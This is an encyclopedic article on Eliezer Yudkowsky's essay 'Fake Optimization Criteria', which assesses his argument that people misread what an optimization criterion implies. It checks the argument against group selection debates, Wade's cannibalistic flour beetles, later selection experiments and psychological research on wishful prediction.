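# Yudkowsky's "Fake Optimization Criteria": Mistaking What We Want for What an Optimizer Will Do

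## What the essay argues

*Fake Optimization Criteria* is a short essay about people's habit of taking a goal that everyone accepts and arguing that it calls for the action they wanted anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, posted it on 10 November 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human judgement. He takes his test case from evolutionary biology because he thinks people can compare what they said a goal would lead to in that field with what it did lead to.

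Yudkowsky had not planned to write this essay. In *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, a post from December 2007, he recalls that he wanted to argue against people who derive all values from one principle, some of whom hoped to program that principle into an artificial superintelligence. He needed an example of somebody getting wrong what a simple criterion implies. The strongest real one he knew was an old dispute among biologists over group selection, which is genetic change that happens because some groups survive or multiply more than others. He decided that he first had to explain evolution and then human values, which took more than a month of posts, including this essay.

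LessWrong's *Original Sequences*, an index of Yudkowsky's blog series, lists the essay twice, under "Against Rationalization" and under "The Simple Math of Evolution". In the 2015 book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, it is the seventh essay of the part called *The Simple Math of Evolution*, right after *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, which tells the biologists' story. Another part of the book, *Fake Preferences*, includes "Fake Selfishness", "Fake Morality" and "Fake Utility Functions" but not this essay, although its title suggests that it belongs with them.

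### Three terms

An optimization process is anything that systematically pushes outcomes toward a target, whether or not it has a mind. LessWrong's *Optimization*, a reference entry that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, suggests recognizing one in practice by checking whether the end is easier to predict than the steps. Someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can predict that Carlsen will win but have no idea where he will move next. A ball rolling down a rugged mountain is best predicted by following the slope step by step, and it may well get stuck in a pit long before the bottom. The entry measures the amount of optimization as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of getting a result at least as good by chance, so a one-in-a-million result represents about 20 bits.

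An optimization criterion is the measure by which an optimization process in effect ranks outcomes. For a chess player, it is winning. For natural selection, on Yudkowsky's account, it is inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting its effects on the reproduction of relatives who share them. For example, in *An Alien God*, an earlier post in the same series, Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes an animal give up one unit of resources so that its brother gains three. A brother shares half the animal's genes, so in copies of the gene, the trade loses 1 and gains 3 × ½ = 1.5. The gene can therefore spread even though the animal carrying it loses out.

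### The argument, premise by premise

1. People can argue from practically any goal to practically any action.
2. They have this skill because it won political contests among their ancestors.
3. In human affairs, therefore, one cannot easily show that a policy fails to follow from a goal.
4. To check, one needs an optimizer with a known criterion and no human wishes mixed in.
5. Natural selection is such an optimizer.
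6. Biologists have predicted what natural selection would produce, and one can set their predictions beside what it did produce.

Yudkowsky concludes that people do misread what a criterion implies, and that cases like these are good material for learning to read one correctly.

All of this assumes that a goal favours some actions over others, however cleverly people argue. In the essay's example, your principle is that everyone should have a laptop, and you have $1 million. You could buy yourself one gem-studded laptop, or ship 5,000 of the plain $200 laptops that the charity One Laptop per Child was then making for schoolchildren in poor countries. Shipping the plain laptops serves your principle better, because 5,000 people get a laptop instead of one.

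A buyer could still defend the gems by arguing that they will make headlines and so attract donors. But the headlines would have to bring in $999,800, enough for another 4,999 plain machines, just to make up the difference. The goal is still clear, but the buyer now relies on a doubtful factual claim to connect the purchase to it. This is typical of rationalization, which means building an argument for a conclusion already chosen on other grounds.

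Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with an Inquisitor who reasons from God's boundless love for people to a duty to burn some of them alive. He compares the Inquisitor to the chemists who believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and who then had to explain why magnesium gets heavier when it burns. He had already written at length about people who stretch a hypothesis to fit any observation, and here he adds people who stretch a goal to fit any action. His claim that "practically any goal implies practically any action" is too strong, since one Inquisitor does not establish it and plenty of rationalizations convince only the people who make them. But the argument requires only that people rationalize this way often, and well enough that a persuasive case for a policy is only weak evidence that the policy follows from the goal.

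Yudkowsky half-jokingly suggests that the skill is inherited. Our ancestors were the people who could best convince the tribe that its welfare required the death of Uglak, a man they hated, and we do not descend from Uglak. He gives no evidence for this, but the rest of the argument hardly needs any, since a habit learned from parents would distort people's reasoning just as well as an inherited one. The hypothesis does imply that the distortion should favor whatever suits the arguer.

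Yudkowsky illustrates the third premise with Robert Mugabe, then president of Zimbabwe. He thinks it a good guess that Mugabe would resign if he cared only for the good of the country, but asks whether one can prove it. Mugabe could no doubt produce an argument for staying, and his critics use the same sort of brain to argue that he should go. The good of a country is also harder to measure than a number of laptops. It has many parts, and nobody knows for certain what a resignation would bring, which leaves plenty of room for convenient factual claims.

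Yudkowsky partly retracts this premise in a parenthesis, where he notes that people's opinions about office politics match their own interests strangely well, even while they deny having such interests. This gives us a way to detect rationalization without a pure optimizer, by checking across many people whether their conclusions track what they stand to gain. But it cannot settle a particular dispute. If the managers and the staff each favour the plan that benefits them, somebody is probably rationalizing, but we don't learn which plan is better for the firm. Finding that out requires an answer key, the subject of the fourth premise. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that could load a complete morality as a data file and output what it recommends for the actual world. Since he has no such machine, he turns to natural selection.

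The sex ratio, which Yudkowsky discusses six days later in *Evolving to Extinction*, is a good example of what reading an answer off the optimization criterion would involve. Every child has exactly one father and one mother, so where females outnumber males ten to one, the average son leaves ten times as many children as the average daughter. Genes for bearing sons then spread until that advantage is gone. The process settles at equal parental investment in the two sexes, and human births are close to evenly split. Anyone who pictures evolution as working for the good of the species should instead expect a surplus of daughters, because it makes a group grow faster. If every mother has four children, a group in which each has one son and three daughters ends up with 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren than a group in which each has two sons and two daughters.

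### How pure an optimizer is natural selection?

The fifth premise is the most open to attack. Yudkowsky writes that the output of natural selection is "optimized only for inclusive genetic fitness", with no mercy, aesthetic taste or political loyalty in it. He adds that selection does not maximize fitness, because "it's not that smart". So he is claiming that selection favors only fitness, not that it produces the fittest possible organisms. Similarly, a weak chess player who wants only to win will make many bad moves through lack of skill, not out of kindness to the opponent.

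Biologists have several reasons to object to the word "only". One is genetic drift, the change in gene frequencies due to chance. Yudkowsky gives the numbers in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, posted the week before. If carriers of a new mutation have on average 1 + s times as many children as everyone else, the mutation has about a 2s probability of spreading through the whole population. A mutation with a 3% advantage, which is large for a mutation, therefore has about a 6% chance of spreading and a 94% chance of being lost through bad luck. (A mutation that does spread this far takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N, or 768 generations when N is 100,000.) Chance also spreads some useless and mildly harmful variants through whole populations, most easily small ones, so some features of organisms were not optimized at all.

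Genetic drift makes any single population a poor guide to what selection favours. But drift is random and has no consistent direction, so comparing several populations under the same conditions largely corrects for it.

Developmental constraint is harder to average away. The light-sensitive cells of the human retina sit behind the nerves that serve them, so the nerves have to pass back through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. Other animals have evolved eyes without this fault. As Yudkowsky explains in *An Alien God*, no single mutation can turn the whole retina around, and an animal with a half-turned retina is blind, so evolution cannot reach the better design. The supply of mutations can also steer evolution. Theoretical results that Stoltzfus reviews in *Climbing Mount Probable* treat evolution as a two-step process in which mutation introduces a variant and selection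 or drift accepts or rejects it. On this view, mutation can itself cause non-random outcomes, because some variants arise more often than others.

Yudkowsky wanted to know which outcomes a criterion favors. Natural selection is an imperfect way to find out, because it produces only what a slow, short-sighted search happens to find under that criterion. A biologist's forecast may fail because the biologist misread the criterion, which is the mistake Yudkowsky wants to expose. But it may equally fail because the biologist read the criterion correctly and was wrong about which mutations would arise.

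Some genes also spread at the expense of the organism carrying them. Normally each of an animal's two copies of a gene has an even chance of reaching each offspring, but some genes are passed on more often than that. *Research challenges Darwin, shows how a gene cheats Mendel's law of segregation* (2016) reports that a team led by Fernando Pardo-Manuel de Villena of the University of North Carolina found certain versions of the mouse gene R2d2 spreading quickly through laboratory and wild populations, even though females that carry them have fewer offspring. Yudkowsky gives other examples in *Evolving to Extinction*. About half of the maize genome consists of stretches of DNA whose main function is to copy themselves elsewhere in the genome. In some mice, a gene on the male sex chromosome makes its carriers father only sons, all of whom inherit it, so its share doubles each generation while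 females grow scarcer.

On the definition given above, inclusive genetic fitness belongs to an organism. R2d2 spreads even though it lowers the inclusive genetic fitness of females that carry it, so the essay's sentence is false as written. It would be correct to say that selection favours whatever gene leaves more copies of itself, which usually, but not always, means favouring fit organisms. Yudkowsky says nearly this in the later post, where he describes natural selection as "really about gene frequencies". The correction is small, but it is awkward because the essay offers natural selection as the rare case where the criterion is known exactly.

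The neuroscientist Romain Brette makes a more general complaint. In his blog series *What is computational neuroscience?*, he questions whether optimization is a good metaphor for evolution, partly because it is hard to specify what evolution is supposed to be optimizing. The peppered moths of England show the difficulty. Dark moths did better once soot had blackened the trees, and pale ones did better again after the air cleared, so there was no fixed target for the moths' colour in advance. The measure, copies left behind, stayed the same throughout and only the winning colour changed, but you can learn very little from that measure until you also know the environment. The complaint is weakest where an experimenter sets the environment and holds it steady.

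Drift, mutational bias and cheating genes can make a forecast wrong, but none of them favors harmony in nature or anything else the forecaster might want, so most of the argument survives. It should replace "optimized only for inclusive genetic fitness" with something like "not optimized for anything people want", at least in populations that nobody is breeding for a purpose. The sixth premise needs only this weaker claim. Yudkowsky is comparing the prediction of the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards, who expected group selection to make animals hold back from breeding, with the behavior of Michael Wade's laboratory beetles, which took to eating eggs and larvae.

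### Practice for harder cases

Toward the end, Yudkowsky raises the objection to his own argument that the breeding habits of insects seem to have nothing to do with ethics. Human morality gives no weight to inclusive genetic fitness when it conflicts with love or fairness, and no human society had the concept before the twentieth century.

He replies that studying fitness is training, not that fitness matters morally. People who cannot tell what one simple criterion implies have little hope of understanding human values, just as someone who cannot pick out "a single pure note" has little hope of following an orchestra. He mentions two principles that people propose to live by, "Always be selfish" and "Always obey the government", and says that we will not see why they are poor ones while we still believe that optimizing genes for fitness yields self-denying animals. Someone who claims to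 live by a single principle usually has many other values and lets them decide which acts to justify by it. A LessWrong summary of "Fake Utility Functions" describes this as smuggling. A professed egoist, for example, explains that keeping promises and loving one's children are really selfish, and the principle looks humane because a humane person is applying it. Natural selection has no other values to smuggle in, so it shows what happens when only one criterion is followed.

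In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky says he often recommends evolutionary biology to friends because the modern field tries to train its students against rationalization. He offers no evidence that this training makes them rationalize less about politics or morals, where no experiment will reveal their mistakes.

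## The biological test: restrained breeding or cannibalism

Wynne-Edwards, of the University of Aberdeen, set out his theory in 1962 in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour*. He observed that wild animals rarely seem to outgrow their food supply, although most could breed fast enough to do so. He compared them to fishermen, who ruin a fishery if every boat catches all it can and do better under an agreed limit. He believed that many animals had evolved similar limits. In his view, territories cap the number of pairs that breed, and gatherings such as the evening flights of starlings show the birds how crowded they are, so that they can breed less when there are too many.

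But an animal that breeds less leaves fewer offspring, so its restraint should disappear. Wynne-Edwards relied on group selection to preserve it. Sinervo's course notes, *Levels of Selection* (1997), explain how this would work. Some groups carry genes for limiting their own breeding. Groups without these genes strip their food supply and die out more often, so the restrained groups take over, even though restraint leaves their members with fewer offspring. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky adds that restrained groups could also send colonists to resettle places where other groups had crashed. He calls this "possible but very difficult".

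### Why critics rejected it

The American biologist George C. Williams led the criticism in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). The main objection is that restraint also benefits animals that don't practise it. If some foxes have fewer cubs, more rabbits survive, but foxes that breed as fast as they can are able to hunt those rabbits too, and they raise their many cubs on food that the others saved. Sinervo adds that individuals are replaced much faster than groups, so unrestrained breeders can take over a group long before it dies out.

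Williams also argued that much apparent restraint benefits the animal itself. Suppose a bird can lay either eight small eggs, of which 30% survive, or four large ones, of which 70% survive. It would raise 2.4 chicks on average from the eight eggs and 2.8 from the four, so individual selection alone favours laying fewer eggs. Yudkowsky notes in the comments under his post that, in the cases Williams examined, the animals' behaviour closely matched what was best for the individual.

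In a later experiment, burying beetles evolved smaller clutches without any selection among groups. These beetles raise their young on a dead animal, and they usually lay too many eggs and then eat some of the larvae. Rebar (2022), in *Experimental evolution of a more restrained clutch size when filial cannibalism is prevented*, removed the parents in some populations before the eggs hatched, so that they could not eat any larvae. After more than 20 generations, females from those populations laid fewer eggs on small corpses than females from populations where parents could still eat larvae. Small families in the wild are therefore poor evidence for Wynne-Edwards's theory.

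### When restraint can spread

Yudkowsky gives the condition for restraint to spread as C/B < F_ST. C is the number of offspring a restrained animal gives up, and B is the total number its neighbours gain as a result. F_ST runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much more genetically alike neighbours are than animals picked at random from the whole population. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) describes it as the share of total variation that lies between groups. The rule has the same form as the one for helping a brother, where C/B was 1/3 and relatedness was 1/2.

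Suppose that a restrained fox raises 1 fewer cub, and that the rabbits it spares let the foxes in its group raise 4 more cubs between them. C/B is then 1/4, so F_ST has to be above 0.25 for restraint to spread. Suppose also that half of all foxes are restrained, and that they make up 60% of some groups and 40% of an equal number of others. The average restrained fox lives in a group that is 52% restrained. It gains 0.52 × 4 = 2.08 cubs from the restraint around it and gives up 1, for a net gain of 1.08. The average unrestrained fox lives in a group that is 48% restrained, so it gains 1.92 cubs and gives up none. The unrestrained foxes do much better, because F_ST is only 0.04. If the groups are 80% and 20% restrained instead, F_ST is 0.36 and the restrained foxes do better, gaining 1.72 cubs to the others' 1.28.

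Groups rarely stay that different, because animals move between them. Yudkowsky cites a computer simulation in which altruism lowers an animal's fitness by 3% and a group made up only of altruists is twice as fit as a group with none. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of the animals that die. Altruists and selfish animals coexist under these conditions. If the groups have 50 members, or if altruists lose 6% of their fitness, the altruists disappear. Halving the benefit also wipes them out or leaves them a small minority. If altruists lose more than 10%, they can survive only in groups of about five members. A fox that forgoes a cub probably loses more than 10% of its fitness, and it shares its rabbits with more than four other foxes.

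Defenders of group selection think models like this make groups too similar. David Sloan Wilson, a biologist and longtime defender of the idea, argues in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* that early theorists assumed a single gene for altruism, so groups with many founders would all start out nearly alike. In real groups, small initial differences can grow because the members affect one another in complicated ways. When Wilson and a student added the same blend of soil microbes to many pots of sterilized soil, some pots soon had a mat of algae and others did not. On the other side, *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that groups may compete mostly with their neighbours. If cooperative groups tend to be next to each other, each has a harder time beating its rivals, and cooperation spreads less easily than the usual models imply.

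### Wade's beetles

Michael Wade, an American biologist, created the necessary conditions in the laboratory. *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976) describes his experiment with red flour beetles, which often eat one another's eggs. He kept many separate populations and counted the adults in each every 37 days. In one treatment he bred the next set of populations from those with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. Each new population came from a single old one, so that differences between groups could build up. In the controls he did not choose between populations, so selection acted only among the individuals within each one.

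The controls fell from over 200 adults to near 50 in nine rounds. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that, after nine rounds, the lines Wade selected for high numbers averaged 178 adults and the lines he selected for low numbers averaged 20. At times the selected lines differed from the controls by more than 200%.

Group selection can therefore be powerful, at least when an experimenter chooses which groups reproduce and allows no migration. But it was not the only cause of the decline in the low lines, because the control populations also shrank by about three quarters, although nobody was selecting for small populations. Wade attributed that decline to selection among individuals. Baer, Travis and Higgins (2000), in *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish*, attribute a general decline in the beetle experiments to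 inbreeding, which weakens the offspring of related parents.

### How accurate is "cannibalism"?

Yudkowsky sums up the result in *Fake Optimization Criteria* with the word "Cannibalism". In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* he says that the adults adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". Wade's abstract, however, attributes the differences in numbers only "in part" to changes in fecundity, developmental time, body weight and cannibalism, and does not state how much each contributed.

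Fecundity here means the number of eggs a female lays. If females in the low lines laid fewer eggs, then part of Wade's result was the reduced breeding that Yudkowsky presents as the naive forecast. Developmental time could also matter, because Wade counted adults on day 37 and a beetle that was still a larva would not have been included. Slow growth could therefore have lowered the count even if no beetle laid fewer eggs or ate any.

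Yudkowsky also seems to attribute the cannibalism to the wrong beetles. Baer and colleagues cite Wade's 1979 follow-up paper for the finding that larvae eating eggs drove the change in population size. Adults also eat eggs. In *Effects of flour conditioning on cannibalism of T. castaneum eggs and pupae*, larvae ate 12 eggs over four days, adult females ate seven, and adult males ate the fewest.

Yudkowsky's only reference for the detail about female larvae is the 1976 paper, and neither its abstract nor Baer and colleagues mention the sex of the victims. A population short of females soon shrinks, so the detail suits his argument and is easy to believe without checking. It is best left out until somebody finds a source for it.

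Even with these corrections, the naive forecast is wrong. A beetle that lays fewer eggs keeps the population down to its own disadvantage, while one that eats its neighbours' eggs does so and also gets a meal and fewer rivals for its young. Yudkowsky's point is that anyone calmly working out the effects of selecting for small populations should have thought of cannibalism early. His argument would have been just as strong if he had described the result as "cannibalism, among other things".

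He leaves out the high lines, which complicate the story. In those lines, selection between groups favoured beetles that left eggs alone, while selection within each group still favoured beetles that ate them. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* mentions signs of this conflict. Cannibalism was one of the things that differed between Wade's treatments, so the high lines probably kept their numbers up partly by eating fewer eggs. Group selection seems to have preserved this kind of self-denial.

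It may have needed very small groups to do so. In a later experiment, Wade and David McCauley varied the number of adults that started each population. Baer and colleagues read the data as showing that selection for high numbers worked with 6 or 12 founders and failed with 24 or 48, while selection for low numbers worked even in the larger populations. They warn that the failure may have been a fluke, but it is what one would expect from C/B < F_ST. Cannibalism benefits the individual and can spread in a group of any size, whereas abstaining from it cannot.

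### Did Wade test Wynne-Edwards's theory?

Wade's experiment tested only part of Wynne-Edwards's theory. Wynne-Edwards thought that restrained groups would survive because they did not exhaust their food. Wade's low lines survived because he chose populations with few adults, regardless of how much flour they had left. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected along these lines in *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, arguing that if cannibalism keeps a predator's numbers low, its prey is still safe, so the experiment supports group selection. A reply pointed out that the original theory was about genes that harm the individual and help the group. The objection is right about the prey, but eating eggs does not harm the eater, so it is not the sacrifice Wynne-Edwards had in mind.

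Wade tested whether animals will evolve to hold back from breeding when small groups do better. The conditions favored Wynne-Edwards's idea, since selection for low numbers was strong and the groups were completely isolated. But the experiment could not show whether restrained groups outlast groups that breed freely in the wild. Yudkowsky relies on field observation for that, and he is vague about it. He writes that foxes did not restrain their breeding, then admits that he has forgotten which species the dispute was about.

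### Experiments with other outcomes

In hens, selection among groups made the animals more peaceful. William Muir of Purdue University tried two ways of breeding for egg production. When he bred from the best layers in each cage, production fell, because those hens had outproduced their cage-mates by attacking them. When he bred from whole cages that laid well, production rose by 160% in six generations, according to ProSocial World. In *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (2013), Muir, Bijma and Schinckel recall that the group-selected hens had nearly perfect plumage and few or no deaths, while the individually selected hens pecked and cannibalized one another.

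Muir selected for more eggs per cage, and killing a cage-mate reduces that number. Wade selected his low lines for fewer adults in the flour, which eating eggs helps to bring about. Group selection has no general tendency toward kindness or cruelty, so a forecaster has to ask which behaviours would change the quantity that determines which groups survive.

The hens in a cage were sisters or half-sisters, so a critic could attribute the result to kinship rather than group selection. Wilson replies that hens lived with their relatives under both breeding methods, so kinship cannot explain the difference between them. Kinship can still strengthen the effect. In the quail experiment, Muir and colleagues bred for weight and found that birds living with half-siblings gained 1.30 grams per round of selection, against 0.13 grams for birds living with non-relatives. Fewer of them died, too, at 6.6%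 against 8.5%. The tenfold difference in weight gain is roughly consistent with likeness between neighbours mattering as much as the formula implies.

Something closer to restraint evolved in parasitic worms. *Group selection on population size affects life-history patterns in the entomopathogenic nematode* (Bashey and Lively, 2009) describes experiments on a species that breeds inside caterpillars. The researchers repeatedly bred worms from the caterpillars that released the most or the fewest. In one of the three experiments, the lines selected for low numbers came to produce fewer worms than the lines selected for high numbers, and those worms were larger and emerged later. The other two experiments showed no lasting response. The paper also describes earlier work on an RNA virus, in which selecting slower-growing populations made the virus less harmful to its host.

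In 2006, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested something closer to Wynne-Edwards's scenario, using groups that could destroy their food supply. They grew a virus with the bacteria it kills in plates of tiny wells, and moved small amounts of fluid between wells. When the fluid went only to neighbouring wells, the viruses evolved to multiply less and used up their bacteria more slowly. When it could go anywhere on the plate, fast-multiplying viruses took over. Restraint of the kind Wynne-Edwards described can therefore evolve, at least in viruses that spread mostly locally.

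Selecting for population size had no detectable effect in fish. Baer and colleagues kept *Heterandria formosa*, a small fish that bears live young, in lines of four tanks each, selecting some lines for high numbers and others for low. Every six weeks they kept the two fullest tanks of each high line and the two emptiest of each low line, then mixed the fish from those two tanks to restock all four. After six rounds the high lines averaged about 160 fish and the low lines about 143, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that the mixing may have kept the tanks alike, but think it more likely that these fish lack inherited habits, such as egg-eating in beetles, through which numbers could change. The experiment was small and could rule out only a fairly strong inherited effect.

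Goodnight, writing five years later, says that every experiment in his table of laboratory studies produced a response to group selection, but the table omits the fish. Dimond (2014), in *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, reports another failure. He selected groups of five female wasps for large numbers of offspring, which changed the ratio of males to females but did not increase the number of offspring.

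### The dispute since

Yudkowsky acknowledges that group selection later revived "somewhat, in drastically different form". In the newer form, any population divided into neighbourhoods has some selection between groups, and biologists who ignore it will miscalculate, but this selection may be too weak to overcome selection among individuals. He adds that the situation changes completely once animals evolve ways to enforce cooperation. In the comments, he says he is criticising the older idea that group selection alone could build complex adaptations requiring large sacrifices, with no enforcement and no barriers such as cell walls to keep groups apart.

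Biologists still disagree about the newer form of group selection. Muir and colleagues report that most biologists think classical group selection is unlikely to produce cooperation, because it works best in small groups of relatives that seldom exchange members and die out completely when they fail. Wilson complains that the laboratory results have changed few minds. Dimond thinks the argument has lasted partly because people define "group" differently. Under some definitions, his wasps were groups that failed to respond to selection, and under others they were not groups at all.

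Even people who take group selection seriously give little support to Wynne-Edwards's own theory. Goodnight, who has run several of the experiments, calls the attempt to explain self-regulating populations one of the field's "dismal failures."

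## Do people predict what they would prefer?

In 2007, Yudkowsky suggested that the group selectionists went wrong because they wanted nature to be harmonious. *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, posted on 4 August 2008, explains how this might happen. It uses the same biologists as its example but describes a different mistake from the one in *Fake Optimization Criteria*.

### Three errors

The buyer of the gem-studded laptop is wrong about what would best serve a goal. He is arguing about what he should do, and he can make this mistake without predicting what anyone else will do.

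Anthropomorphism is a mistake about how something works, in which a person expects something that is not human to think or act as a human would. Yudkowsky imagines an obvious case, in which a biologist says that evolution will make predators restrain their breeding because that is how he would build them. The expectation need not be hopeful, since a picnicker who believes that a wasp bears him a grudge is also anthropomorphizing.

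Anthropomorphic optimism is Yudkowsky's name for predicting that a non-human process will produce an outcome that ranks high in one's own preferences. The forecaster then defends the prediction in the process's own terms. In Yudkowsky's parody, the biologists insist that restrained foxes will outbreed unrestrained ones. This makes the biologists' preference harder to spot, because they argue only about foxes and their offspring and never mention what they would like.

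The same biologists can illustrate both essays because natural selection roughly follows its criterion, so someone who misreads the criterion will also mispredict the result. With people, you can make one mistake without the other. For example, you could be right that the good of Zimbabwe required Mugabe to resign and still be wrong to expect him to do it.

### How a preference could become a prediction

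Yudkowsky describes the brain as a process that searches for options its owner would rank highly. There are too many possible actions to consider them all, so an efficient brain never thinks of most of the bad ones.

Suppose your tribe will soon run short of food. You might propose that each couple have only one child until the shortage is over. You would not have to reject hopping everywhere on one leg or chewing off your toes, because these ideas would never occur to you. Nor would you think of having as many children as possible and then eating your neighbours' children.

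Failing to consider cannibalism does no harm while you are planning for the tribe, since you would have rejected it anyway. It becomes a problem when you use the same brain to predict natural selection, under which options rank differently. Genes for breeding freely and eating other animals' young would quickly replace genes for restraint, so selection favors the option you never considered far more than the one you thought of first. Your forecast will be wrong because the right answer was not among the options you compared.

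Yudkowsky adds that there is no obvious reason for restraint to arise before cannibalism, because the two seem about equally simple as mutations. In Wade's experiment, cannibalism was probably more likely to arise first, since flour beetles already ate eggs and selection only had to strengthen the habit.

This account combines two causes of error, failing to imagine an outcome and wishing for a different one. A biologist who does not care whether foxes starve could still overlook cannibalism, and showing him a list of possible outcomes might correct his forecast. A biologist who strongly wants harmony might see cannibalism on the list and still argue against it. Yudkowsky does not separate the two cases, and he quotes no biologists to show that they never thought of cannibalism.

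### Why telling them does not help

Telling the biologist that evolution does not work like him does not correct his forecast. Yudkowsky, who says he sometimes meets the undisguised form of the error in his own work on AI, reports that people given this warning keep their conclusion and look for another reason why evolution would do the same thing. He thinks the biologists arrived at group selection in this way, starting from the idea of restraint and then finding a mechanism for it. The biologist's conclusion never depended on the reason he first gave, so he replaces that reason with a more respectable one and his forecast stays just as wrong.

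Predicting what we would prefer can be useful among people. If you convince your tribe that having one child each is in everyone's interest, they may do it, and your prediction comes true. Yudkowsky suggests that people also evolved to convince themselves, because they argue better for what they believe. Persuasion doesn't work on natural selection, though, because arguments don't change which genes leave more copies.

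A reader of *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* objected that mathematicians often feel that a result is true and work backwards to a proof. Another reader answered that a valid proof is enough to show that a result is true, whereas outside mathematics you can make a good case for something false by leaving out some of the evidence. In the same post, Yudkowsky says that you should be able to weigh an idea neutrally even if "a lunatic on LSD" suggested it. He does not claim that an idea is false because somebody wished for it.

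### Experiments on wishful prediction

People often expect what they want. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to. Experts show a similar pattern in *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, a survey in which they tended to rate the scenarios they found more desirable as more probable, with a correlation of 0.43 (1 would be a perfect match).

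These figures do not show that the wish caused the forecast. The psychologists Krizan and Windschitl (2009) point out in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* that what voters know about a candidate may lead them both to like him and to expect him to win. Some people also come to support whoever they think will win.

Experimenters avoid this problem by controlling which outcome a person wants. In the usual design, participants learn what share of a pack of cards is marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money. Then they predict whether the card they draw will be marked. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) combined 12 samples totaling 841 people. The odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. For example, if 40% of people predict a marked card when it would lose them money, about 60% predict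 it when it would win them money.

But wanting a card did not change how likely people said it was. Across nine samples with 286 people, the average effect was 0.01 standard deviations. For contests and other events not decided purely by chance, the average effect across five experiments with 409 people was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, and the results varied widely.

Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2023), in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, compared predictions with likelihood judgments about a real basketball game. A coin toss assigned each of 269 students a team, and the students would get a candy bar if their team won. They watched about six minutes of the game, stopping with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball and trailed by one point. When the researchers asked which team would win, 75.4% of students chose their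 own, compared with only 48.9% when they asked which team was more likely to win.

Most of the gap came from students who had the white team. Of those asked for a prediction, 74.1% predicted a white win, but only 31.1% of those asked about likelihood called a white win more likely. Many who predicted a white win were probably expressing a hope or a hunch. Park and colleagues also mention a study in which many oil experts predicted that a well would succeed even though they put its chances below 30%.

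The card experiments therefore support Yudkowsky less than they first appear to. A student who backs the white team with ten seconds left may know that it will probably lose. Wynne-Edwards defended his theory in a whole book, so it was more than a hunch.

Wishes influence predictions more when the evidence is unclear. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues showed this with toy car races in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They assigned each of 53 students to a blue or a yellow team and let them examine each pair of cars before a race. When the cars looked equally fast, students on the yellow team predicted a yellow win 75% of the time and students on the blue team 43% of the time. When the yellow car was clearly better, the figures were 85% and 83%. In 1962 nobody had tried selecting among groups of animals in the laboratory to see what would evolve,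 so the biologists had about as much room for wishful thinking as the students did when the cars looked equally fast.

Fear can distort what people think they have seen. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues ran five experiments with 1,714 people, who had to say which of two patterns had appeared on a screen. One pattern brought a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or, in most of the experiments, a loss of money. People were worse at recognizing that pattern, especially when it was hard to make out. When the pattern could bring a gain instead, they showed no wishful thinking and leaned towards pessimism.

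Rewards for accuracy reduced the bias only sometimes. In the first three experiments, even a bonus up to 200 times as large did not reduce it. In the fourth, people could look for as long as they liked, and the larger bonus reduced bias among those it led to take more care. Experience does not reliably remove the bias either. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey and colleagues, 2011) collected weekly predictions from American football fans through the 2008 season. The fans remained too hopeful about their own teams despite accuracy rewards and plenty of feedback.

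To study how the bias arises, Strueder, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, asked 147 people to predict the colour of a square picked at random from a two-colour grid. They fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to decide. People needed less evidence to predict the colour they wanted, and they more readily took what they saw as evidence for it. But desire may not be the only cause. Russo and Corbin (2016), in *Not by desire alone*, found that some of the bias in baseball fans came from wanting their forecast to be consistent with the preference they had just stated.

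These experiments support the claim that people's wishes can influence their predictions. They do not test Yudkowsky's account of how people search for possible outcomes, because the participants chose from outcomes the researchers had listed, whereas his biologists supposedly never thought of the right one. The participants also usually had something to gain or lose, while Wynne-Edwards would not have received a prize if foxes had fewer cubs.

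### Arguing and predicting

Psychologists have better evidence that wishes bias how people judge arguments. They call this motivated reasoning, and Ziva Kunda reviewed the research on it in 1990. For instance, people find a claim less convincing when it would be bad news for them, and they think less of a test they did badly on. Kunda also argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a reasonable justification for it.

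Krizan and Windschitl find this evidence compelling but warn against assuming that it also applies to forecasts. People who predict a card will soon see it, and may avoid predicting the one they want for fear of being wrong or disappointed, whereas someone who decides that a test was unfair may never find out if that was true. Wynne-Edwards's situation was closer to the second, because his theory mainly explained what animals already did, and Wade's results came 14 years after his book. The research on motivated reasoning is therefore probably more relevant to him than the card experiments are.

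The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge their arguments. This would explain why people are much better at finding reasons for their own side than against it. Their theory resembles Yudkowsky's story about Uglak, but Yudkowsky mentions only the benefit to the person arguing. In Mercier and Sperber's theory, listeners also benefit because they learn to tell good arguments from bad ones, so people who disagree can reach a better answer together than alone. This is roughly what happened in the dispute over group selection, when Williams and other critics found the weakness in Wynne-Edwards's theory.

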